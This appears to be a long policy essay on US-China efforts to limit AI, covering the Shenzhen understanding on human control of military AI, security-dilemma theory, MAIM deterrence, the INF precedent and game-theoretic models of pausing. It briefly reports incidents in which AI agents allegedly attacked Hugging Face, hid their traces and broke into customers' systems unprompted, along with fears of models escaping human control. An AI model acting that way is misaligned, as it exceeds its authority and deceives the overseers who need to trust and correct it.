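| Shenzhen, November: safety | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Closer coordination against safety risks |
| Shenzhen, November: human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control, with no mention of military use |

The accounts match most closely on the dialogue and the incident channel, which are arrangements for talking, and less closely on what either government would have to refrain from doing.

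The two sides' accounts differ even on the name of the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Beijing still uses "AI" in its readouts. This may only be a difference in house style, but it could cause trouble in a treaty. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields, whereas the White House uses it for AI in general. Under the White House's usage, a ban on developing superintelligence would forbid the whole industry rather than only a future kind of system.

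China's phrase about human control has been more consistent. In September Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In November he said that the two countries should ensure it "always remains under human control", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The phrase is far broader than anything Bessent described, since it covers a company's chatbot as well as an army's drones. But it is also vaguer, because it leaves open who has to be in control and of what.

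Shared wording can also hide a disagreement. After the Beijing summit, both governments said they wanted a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two readouts and finds that the governments meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) added that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By November, Xi was describing it as based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Beijing had apparently adopted the American terms and added "respect". This kind of imitation is very easy, because neither government has to change a policy to borrow a phrase.

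*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) analyses more than 40 government policies and company documents from the two countries in their original languages, sorting their contents by the risks they raise and the kinds of governance they favour. It finds strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. These findings help identify topics for dialogue, which was the study's purpose. They are weaker evidence of convergence on limits, because two governments can both worry about unreliable systems while one bans them from some uses and the other only recommends testing.

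### Declarations among many states

Governments have also tried to agree on AI in larger groups, but the United States and China have often stayed out. In February 2026, Spain hosted the third international summit on responsible military use of AI, in A Coruña. Of the 85 countries that took part, 35 signed the closing declaration, but the United States and China did not. The figures come from the newspaper Beijing Daily, as relayed in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

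The newspaper's reporter, Jin Liang, argued that the United States refused because it wanted to protect its lead in military AI, while China found the principles vague and thought they did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that started early. This is a Chinese view of American motives, and it isn't entirely consistent. Jin first explains the American refusal as a rejection of binding rules, then says both countries saw little value in the declaration because it lacked binding force. A government can refuse to sign a text because it is too strict or too weak, so the reason can't be inferred from the missing signature alone.

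China's position at A Coruña sounded stricter than the declaration's critics might suggest. Its delegate, Li Chijiang, said that weapon systems must "always remain under human control" and that China would not enter an AI arms race. Li called on countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage", a request that is easier for a country that is catching up to make than for the leader. But Li also said that China would keep developing military AI according to its security needs.

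The UN Security Council took up AI on 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi held talks at the White House. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If it does, that would be a limit by separate decision.

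Three days later, Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel. It resembles the last of Amodei's steps, but without the ban or the verification that were supposed to come before it. Governments can agree on alerts more easily because each can carry on as before until something goes wrong.

Speakers at the Council also disagreed about which limits would be safe. Pakistan's foreign minister wanted to keep human judgment and control over AI, but warned against safety measures that deny technology to other countries. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that when his company tried to defend itself against the summer's attack, the safeguards on closed American models blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue saw a larger danger in a few companies and countries controlling AI. A rule against publishing powerful models would increase that danger, even if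 it kept them away from criminals.

Two more attempts at wider agreement followed in November. On the 9th, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on the 23rd António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

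The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have come closest to producing law. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. They left open whether it would be legally binding. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

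The major powers' votes in the UN General Assembly suggest how hard that decision will be. The United States, Britain and France voted for Resolution 78/241, on autonomous weapons, which passed in December 2023. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. In a 2025 vote on another resolution on these weapons, Russia again voted against and China again abstained, but the United States switched from support to opposition. This brought the American vote into line with Russia's but moved the two countries further from a common rule.

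### What the Shenzhen understanding would limit

The Shenzhen understanding is a hard test for any claim of convergence because it concerns what armed forces may do and both presidents are said to have accepted it. Its exact content is uncertain, since Bessent described it three ways in one interview. He said first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The table applies each version, read literally, to some possible cases.

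| Case | Any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | No major launch without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI opens a war by ordering air strikes itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An officer launches an offensive, then drones choose their own targets | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| A ship's guns fire automatically at an incoming missile | Forbidden | Allowed, if this is not "major" | Allowed, if this is not "major" |
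| A military AI breaks into a rival's power grid on its own | Forbidden | Depends on "major" | Depends on "major" |
| AI proposes 200 targets an hour and an officer approves each | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

All three versions forbid the first case, the one most people would think of, but they differ on the second, which may matter more in practice. The broadest version would prohibit an offensive in which drones picked their own targets, while the narrowest would allow it if an officer had given the order to begin.

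"Major" could refer to the number of people killed, the kind of weapon, the importance of the target or the risk of a wider war. A threshold based on numbers would also raise the problem of how to add up small actions. If a thousand drones may each attack one vehicle without approval because a single attack is minor, together they can destroy an army without anyone having approved a major action. The power-grid case is difficult because the intrusion may kill no one when it happens but might later allow the intruder to black out a city.

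"Involved" is just as vague. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, which leaves little time to do more than trust the software. A person might also be involved by setting the rules in advance, or by watching with the power to stop an attack. These arrangements leave very different amounts of judgment to the human, yet a government could truthfully describe any of them as human involvement. The Lima understanding covers a narrower subject, so it has less of this problem.

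Even a precise rule could bind the two countries unequally. Suppose both promised that a person would approve every drone strike. An army that kept its radio links would lose some speed, but one whose links the enemy had jammed would have to stop its drone strikes or break the promise. The burden on each side would depend on how well its communications held up in a war, which neither side can know in advance or would want to discuss with the other.

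It is also unclear how far China regards itself as committed. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military AI, though the omission is not a denial. Bessent's description fits what China said at A Coruña, where Li put human control in broader terms and without the word "major", so Xi probably would not have found the principle hard to accept. But when two governments agree on a principle they both already held, as in the Lima understanding, they have made separate decisions that happen to match. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentions any weapon, order or plan that either side gave up in exchange.

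Two governments can benefit from stating what each already intends, because their officials then have an agreed sentence to quote in a crisis. But the current American and Chinese statements on military AI do not match closely enough to count as one limit, even setting aside whether either side could check the other's compliance. If Trump and Xi do mean the same thing, they could publish a single text in both languages that defines "major" and "involved", without revealing or scrapping any weapons.

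## How ideas of security would have to change

In Shenzhen, neither government had to change its view of what makes it secure. An equivalent limit on AI development would require that change, because at least one of them would have to forgo building a system that it could build and expected to be useful. Whether a government will do this depends on its security paradigm, meaning its basic assumptions about where danger comes from and what reduces it.

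### Superiority, deterrence and common security

Superiority is the view that a state is safe when it is ahead. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", as *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reported. A government with this view favours limits that slow its rival more than itself, such as export controls, and the leader has no reason to accept equivalent limits. The best argument for the view is that a leader can use part of its lead to make its systems safe, and use its stronger models to repair its defences before anyone else has models that could breach them. But the leader then has to slow down at some point, and two weeks after his September remark Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

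Deterrence is the view that a state is safe when it can punish or stop a rival that crosses a line, even if the state isn't ahead. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, more warheads added little safety. A government that relies on deterrence can accept limits as long as they leave it able to carry out its threat.

The third view, common security, is that rivals can be safe only with each other's cooperation. The phrase became widely known through *Common Security* (1982), the report of an international commission led by Olof Palme, who returned as Sweden's prime minister that year. Its members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet foreign-policy adviser. They reasoned that neither side could win a nuclear war or protect its people from one, so neither could become safer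 by making the other feel less safe. The commission proposed roughly equal forces at lower levels and a strip of central Europe without battlefield nuclear weapons.

Common security is the most natural basis for equivalent AI limits, and AI somewhat strengthens the case for it. Nuclear weapons threatened each side mostly through the other's decisions, including mistaken ones. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could do harm that no government had decided on, and Americans could suffer from a Chinese developer's mistake as well as from an American one. An eight-month lead would not protect them from either mistake.

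Officials readily combine these views. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, AsiaOne reported. He added that the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with that competition.

### The security dilemma

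Bessent called the lead a defence, and he may well see it that way, but it looks different from Beijing. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind, and all can end up worse off even though none wanted a fight.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) uses two variables to explain why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis split this into two questions: does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces, and, with the forces states have, is it better to strike first or to wait? The second variable is whether a state's rivals can tell its defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress can't invade a neighbour, whereas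 a tank division can either invade or repel an invasion. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't tell defence from attack | Most dangerous. Each side arms to be safe and so threatens the other | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be safe with similar forces |
| Rivals can tell defence from attack | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but an aggressor can still win | Safest. States buy defences, and these frighten nobody |

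AI does badly on the second variable because it is dual-use. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model to design drugs or one to plan air strikes, so even an honest government would struggle to show that a new cluster was for defence.

The first variable is harder to settle. In hacking, it depends largely on whether attackers or defenders get the strongest models first. Qi (2026) of Peking University, in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, is more worried about nuclear weapons, and writes that AI may help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces. In a crisis, the weaker side might then conclude that it had to use its weapons or lose them. Defence had the advantage in the Cold War in the sense that neither side could disarm the other by striking first. AI could weaken that protection even if no one built another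 warhead.

In the extreme version of the attacker's advantage, the first country with superintelligence could disable its rivals' defences and dominate them permanently. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says Bessent has said roughly this about China. Sheehan doubts it, and says nuclear specialists find the idea very hard to accept. There is no experience to settle the disagreement, but a government that believes the idea will want to be first and will fear a rival's cheating far more, whether or not the idea is true.

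Jervis's scheme suggests that governments could ease the dilemma without trusting each other, by making defence easier or making it easier to recognise. Qi proposes a communication channel for military AI, for the limited purpose of finding out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, leaving blame for later. This would reduce misreading in a crisis but would not change what either side builds beforehand.

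Qi also thinks the "security dilemma" label is too kind to both governments. It assumes states that only want to keep what they have, but Qi argues that the United States and China each hope to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour. If Qi is right, reassurance will not be enough. A limit would also have to keep each side safe from a rival that wanted more than safety, which is one reason governments care how much the rival gains.

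### Relative gains

Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rival, as distinct from what it gains in all. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states turn down deals that would benefit them if a rival would benefit more, because today's partner may use the difference against them later. He expressed the idea as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Grieco expected k to be higher between rivals than between allies.

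Suppose an AI limit would be worth 10 to the United States and 16 to China, on a scale that combines safety, money and power. If k, the weight Washington gives to the 6-point gap, is 1, the limit is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to Washington, which should sign. If k is 2, it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and Washington should refuse, even though the limit would leave it better off in absolute terms. Trump sounded like a president with a high k in September when he explained why he did not want to govern AI together with Xi. According to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he said it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, and he wanted to keep the lead.

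Duncan Snidal replied to this argument in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He found that the concern can block cooperation between two states but weakens quickly as the number of states grows, because a state that gains less than its partner still gains relative to every state outside the deal. In the example, the United States falls behind by 6 if it measures itself against China alone. If it measures itself against the average of China and a third power that gains nothing, that average gain is 8, and the United States comes out ahead by 2.

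This offers little reassurance about AI, because the case Snidal conceded is close to the current one. No third power has a share of compute close to that of the United States or China, and Washington does not compare itself with an average of other countries. When Trump says the country is leading, he names China first, then "everyone else".

In Grieco's formula, a larger shared gain offers a more promising way out. If both governments came to believe that the limit also prevented a disaster that would hit them equally, each might value the limit at another 30. Washington's gain would then be 40 and Beijing's 46. China would still gain 6 more, but even with k at 2 the deal would be worth 28 to the United States. Washington would refuse only if k were above 6.7, compared with 1.7 before. A government can therefore remain rivalrous and suspicious and still come to favour a limit, if it becomes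 frightened enough of a shared disaster that the limit would prevent.

The argument omits the harm to a government if another party cheats. A government that values an intact agreement at 40 might assign a large negative value to a broken one. Deterrence is supposed to address this risk.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, makes the best-known proposal for deterrence in AI. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that seemed about to build superintelligence would threaten other states whether it succeeded or lost control of the result. Those states would therefore have good reason to wreck the project, and could use covert sabotage,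 open cyberattacks or physical attacks to do it. If every government knows this, none will start such a project.

Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens nuclear retaliation after an attack, so it can wait until it is certain what has happened. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished. It therefore has to learn of the project in time, judge correctly how close it is to completion, and act on that judgment while the rival says it is building an ordinary commercial product.

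*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also opposes a race, accepts that MAIM would slow both sides down but raises two main objections. The threats could lead to military escalation, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable if the leading projects learned to withstand cyberattack and other sabotage, because missiles would then be the only threat left.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject the charge that they recommend attacking other countries' data centres. They reply that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, much as Cold War strategists described mutual destruction without wanting a nuclear war, and they contrast this with earlier proposals that one country should seize a monopoly on superintelligence. This is a fair answer to the charge of advocacy. They also think states can keep the arrangement stable, for instance by agreeing on which projects count as threatening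 and by building data centres far from cities. Their answer to the objection about stability is weaker, because they claim only that MAIM can prevent escalation "if carefully maintained", and maintaining it would require rivals to cooperate on definitions during a race.

Deterrence might still produce restraint without trust, and the restraint would be equal in one sense, because the same level of capability would be forbidden to everyone. Each side would hold the other to that limit without a treaty or inspectors. In practice, the limit would stop the United States first, since American developers are closer to it, and for a while China would make most of the threats.

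The leader could escape the threat of sabotage by making its projects harder to attack. Under MAIM, a well-protected data centre would look like preparation for a breakout, even though such protection is usually a good thing and several AI safety proposals call for it to stop thieves from stealing the weights. Missile defence had the same effect in the Cold War, because a side that felt protected might be readier to strike. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which they signed on the same day as SALT I. To keep MAIM stable, Washington and Beijing might similarly have to promise to leave their most valuable laboratories vulnerable, which would take at least as much nerve as accepting a ceiling on training.

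Schelling pointed out that a threat must also carry a promise, because warning someone not to take another step works only if they believe you will hold your fire when they stop. China could hardly be sure that the United States would leave a struggling Chinese project alone, and the United States would have the same doubt about China. Neither could be sure that the other would see its restraint. Deterrence therefore reduces the need for trust but, like a treaty, still requires reliable information about the other side's projects. It is more believable as a backstop to an agreed limit, giving a state that catches a violator some response short of war, than as a replacement for one.

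### The Soviet change of mind

Common security requires a larger change of outlook than deterrence does, and the Soviet Union in the 1980s is usually cited as evidence that a great power can make one. After Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in March 1985, he and his advisers developed what they called "new thinking" in foreign policy, and much of it resembled the Palme Commission's report. Arbatov, who had sat on the commission, was one of these advisers. At the Communist Party congress in February 1986, Gorbachev said that security could only be mutual, and that it did the Soviet Union no good if the United States felt less secure.

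Gorbachev acted on this idea in December 1987, when he and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To reach zero, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so accepting the same limit meant that the side with more missiles gave up more. Gorbachev even included a missile, known in the West as the SS-23, that his generals said had a range below the treaty's lower limit, and they resented his decision for years.

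The terms were close to those Reagan had proposed in 1981, which Soviet leaders rejected as one-sided. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks as American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. Historians disagree about what changed in Moscow over the next four years.

One explanation is the influence of ideas. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how Soviet scientists and their Western contacts carried arguments for restraint to the leadership. The physicist Andrei Sakharov is one example. Until early 1987 Gorbachev refused to sign any agreement on medium-range missiles unless Reagan also restricted his planned space-based missile defence. In mid-February Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that the defence would never work well enough to matter and that Gorbachev should drop the condition. Gorbachev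 dropped it two weeks later. The timing doesn't prove that Sakharov persuaded him, since some officials had been saying the same thing, but the American programme had not changed in those two weeks.

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the Soviet retreat mainly by economic weakness. Soviet growth had slowed, the armed forces took a much larger share of the economy than America's did, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer. They point out that many officials who did not favor new thinking also saw that the burden was too heavy and had no good alternative. Under this explanation, the new ideas mostly helped to justify a retreat that was already necessary.

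American admirers of Reagan favour a third explanation, that pressure produced the treaty. The new missiles in Western Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and without them Moscow would have had nothing to gain by giving up its own. This explains well why a bargain was possible, but less well why it came when it did. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983, and signed the treaty only under a different leader.

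None of the three is enough alone. The economy was already in trouble under Gorbachev's predecessors, who kept the old policy anyway. Gorbachev might never have acted on his ideas if that policy had been cheap. The most reasonable reading is that economic weakness made a policy based on the old assumptions hard to afford, American missiles gave Moscow something to gain in return for cuts, and the new ideas led it to choose a treaty with deep, unequal cuts over another decade of complaining and economising.

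The case is less encouraging for AI than it first appears, because the weaker power made the larger concession. The Soviet Union had more missiles of this kind, but it was weaker overall and could hope to save money and gain access to Western trade. For AI, the larger cuts would fall on the United States, which leads in compute and models and has the bigger economy. Neither economic weakness nor Chinese pressure is likely to make Washington give up its lead, so a US concession would have to come almost entirely from the remaining explanation, a change in ideas. Pressure could help bring China to a bargain, since export controls already make it more expensive for China to compete, but in 1983 pressure at first only led the Soviet Union to walk out of the talks.

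Ideas of security can also change back. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a missile the treaty banned, an accusation Russia denied. By then, neither government was talking about common security.

### Signs of change in 2026

China's official language about the dangers of AI became darker during the autumn. In mid-September Beijing was still dismissing American warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The columnist thought China's leaders were more worried about people using AI to tear society apart. On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) under the name Qing Yuan. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of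 escaping human constraints. Qing adds that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qing also concludes, as common security would suggest, that no country can manage such risks alone, and asks governments to oppose placing one country's security above another's.

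The rest of the essay is more familiar. Qing blames unnamed countries for treating AI too broadly as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small groups outside the United Nations, so the appeal for equal security is also a complaint about the United States. Qing's remedies begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Qing wants governments to draw safety red lines but does not name any, and never proposes slowing AI development. Qing reports that criminals used open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and that flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. Yet Qing also lists open-source sharing among the kinds of cooperation that mistrust is holding back.

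It is also unclear whose opinion the essay represents. Jacquesthibs notes that some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. The same post describes Chinese developers moving towards the self-improving AI that Qing fears. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

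Xi's repeated phrase about keeping AI "under human control" fits the essay but predates it. He came closer to common security in his talks with Trump in September, when, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that the right thing was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". This is easy for the country that is behind to say, since the other has more strengths to draw on. Two days later, Trump gave the answer of the country that is ahead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

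Trump's statements on AI have changed more than Xi's, though he began less concerned about the risks. In September he compared fears of AI to hoaxes and said he did not want to govern it with Xi. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He has also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

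In eight weeks the president went from talking about a hoax to talking about joint guardrails, and he may go back just as quickly. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his Shenzhen remarks with Xi's. The administration's stated aim has not changed. The website where the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) presented his Shenzhen interview puts "Lead the World in SI" first among its priorities. Public opinion may matter more in the long run. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

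Military programmes are better evidence of how governments think about security than speeches are, because they cost money and officials plan them years ahead. Qi describes the American and Chinese programmes as still accelerating. The United States wants to field AI faster to keep its advantage in future wars. Xi has repeatedly called for the "intelligentization" of China's armed forces, meaning the use of AI throughout them, as part of a plan to modernise them by 2035 and make them world-class by mid-century. Both governments have some rules on how these programmes proceed, but the rules do not limit the programmes' size or speed. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review of certain autonomous weapons by senior officials, while China calls for military AI to be controllable.

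Even Chinese scholars who favour cooperation propose only modest changes to ideas of security. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) hopes the two countries will see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and not only as technological competitors, which is close to the Palme Commission's idea. But Sun would postpone substantive military talks, because neither side will soon be open about its nuclear and other strategic forces. Sun also thinks both should consider the benefits, too, of combining AI with nuclear systems.

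Gorbachev's speeches became believable when he gave up things his generals wanted to keep. Neither Trump nor Xi has yet offered anything on AI that would upset his own generals, so by the Soviet standard both governments have so far only made speeches.

### The beliefs each government would have to give up

Both governments could give up the specific beliefs that stand in the way of equivalent limits and still see each other as rivals and rely on nuclear or conventional weapons for deterrence.

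| Government | Belief to give up | What it would have to believe instead |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Being ahead in AI is enough to keep the country safe | Some dangers from AI reach the leader as surely as the follower |
| United States | A rule shared with China is a loss if China gains more from it | A rule can be worth having even if it narrows the lead |
| United States | Warnings of catastrophe are a hoax, and existing law can deal with the rest | The danger is real enough to justify giving up some capability |
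| China | Limits that Washington proposes are mainly a way to hold China back | A limit can serve China's safety even if the leader suggested it |
| China | It can develop AI as fast as it needs, for its armed forces too, and still keep it under control | At some point safety requires stopping, including in military laboratories |

The second American belief is probably the hardest to change. A president could accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that the United States must therefore develop it first. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, already argues that heavy regulation would mean losing "the race to China", KSL reported. More evidence of danger would count against his argument only if it showed that winning was dangerous too, for example if an American system caused serious harm while its developer was well ahead and trying to be careful. The summer's hacking incidents, in which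 American companies' own agents broke into customers' systems without being instructed to, are a small piece of evidence of that kind.

Beijing's suspicion is hard to give up partly because it is reasonable. American export controls do aim to hold China back, and Trump has said openly that he wants to keep the lead. Washington could ease that suspicion by proposing a limit that required American companies to give up something visible from the first day. China's other belief has had less scrutiny, because a country that is behind seldom has to decide whether to stop. Many Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another of the experts Thompson interviewed. That approach works only as long as the Americans solve those problems first and let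 others see how.

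## Whether mutual restraint would leave either side exposed

Thompson breaks the usual case against slowing AI into four steps: the United States must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, it can't slow down unless China does, China won't, and therefore the United States can't. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the names exchanged. If both governments believed it, both would keep going even if each would rather stop.

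### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Dario Amodei used to accept this argument. In January 2026 he thought slowing AI was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Puel attributes the change to companies' increasing use of AI to design the next generation of AI, and to the summer's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves and concealed traces of their activity. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

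Amodei still held that the United States could slow down only to the extent that China would not catch up, as The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) summarises it. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers", Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). China would therefore be negotiating about restraint while losing access to chips. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" meant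 to curb China's AI development.

Among Amodei's American rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Trump refused, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected that the early leaders wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. He added that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. In August, according to Fortune (2026), he had said that a regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

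Sacks's two objections don't fit together well. If every leading American developer took his advice and slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much ground as it would if a law required them to.

### Evidence on the premises about China

The premise that the United States can't slow down alone is partly right, but it conflates slowing with stopping. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities a lead in AI covers, how long it lasts, and how a slight advantage in models would become military domination.

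Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can safely slow down because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. (Epoch AI's figures imply about seven times.) As AI does more of the research, extra compute increasingly works like extra staff. One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. This is a serious objection because a nine-to-one advantage split evenly among five companies would give each less than twice the compute of a pooled China.

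In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how far a leading country could slow down alone. In his illustrative scenario, two countries racing at full speed run an 80% risk of catastrophe. A leader that is six months ahead can stop completely for 12 months before the follower catches up, and if it spends that year on safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If the follower also stops for the year, the risk falls to 27%. Nearly all the benefit in the first year therefore comes from the leader's own pause. A joint pause becomes valuable because it can last longer, and after 24 months it reduces the risk to 7%.

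Those figures assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is still 94% if the leader pauses alone. If the leader instead caps its monthly risk while the follower races, most of the delay comes late, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The total risk then rises to 97%, higher than if both countries raced.

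Beijing's own statements support the premise that China won't slow down. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, expects Xi to tell Americans who fear their own AI to slow it down themselves. But he doubts that China is running the same race, comparing the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Sheehan similarly told Thompson that China's main policy, "AI+", aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science and other fields.

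Some Chinese developers are more ambitious. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most fields. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect such AI to emerge slowly, through robots and experience of the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden leap in software. If she is right, a ban on self-improving software would interfere more with American plans than Chinese ones.

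China's refusal in September is weak evidence of what it would do if the United States offered to slow down as well. Beijing was rejecting a company executive's essay, which also asked for tighter chip controls and which the US president had rejected too. Singer, in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), thinks the refusal probably reflects US-China rivalry rather than a permanent position, and that China's stance may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

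American opinion is just as hard to interpret. Someone who favoured slowing AI in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll might not favour it if China kept going.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Sheehan accepts that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint as long as it is sure the other will show restraint too. The two games can look the same from outside, because frightened players race in both.

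Gan builds a prisoner's dilemma from assumed numbers. Each government values survival at 1 and sole control over the results of AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

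| Prisoner's dilemma | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
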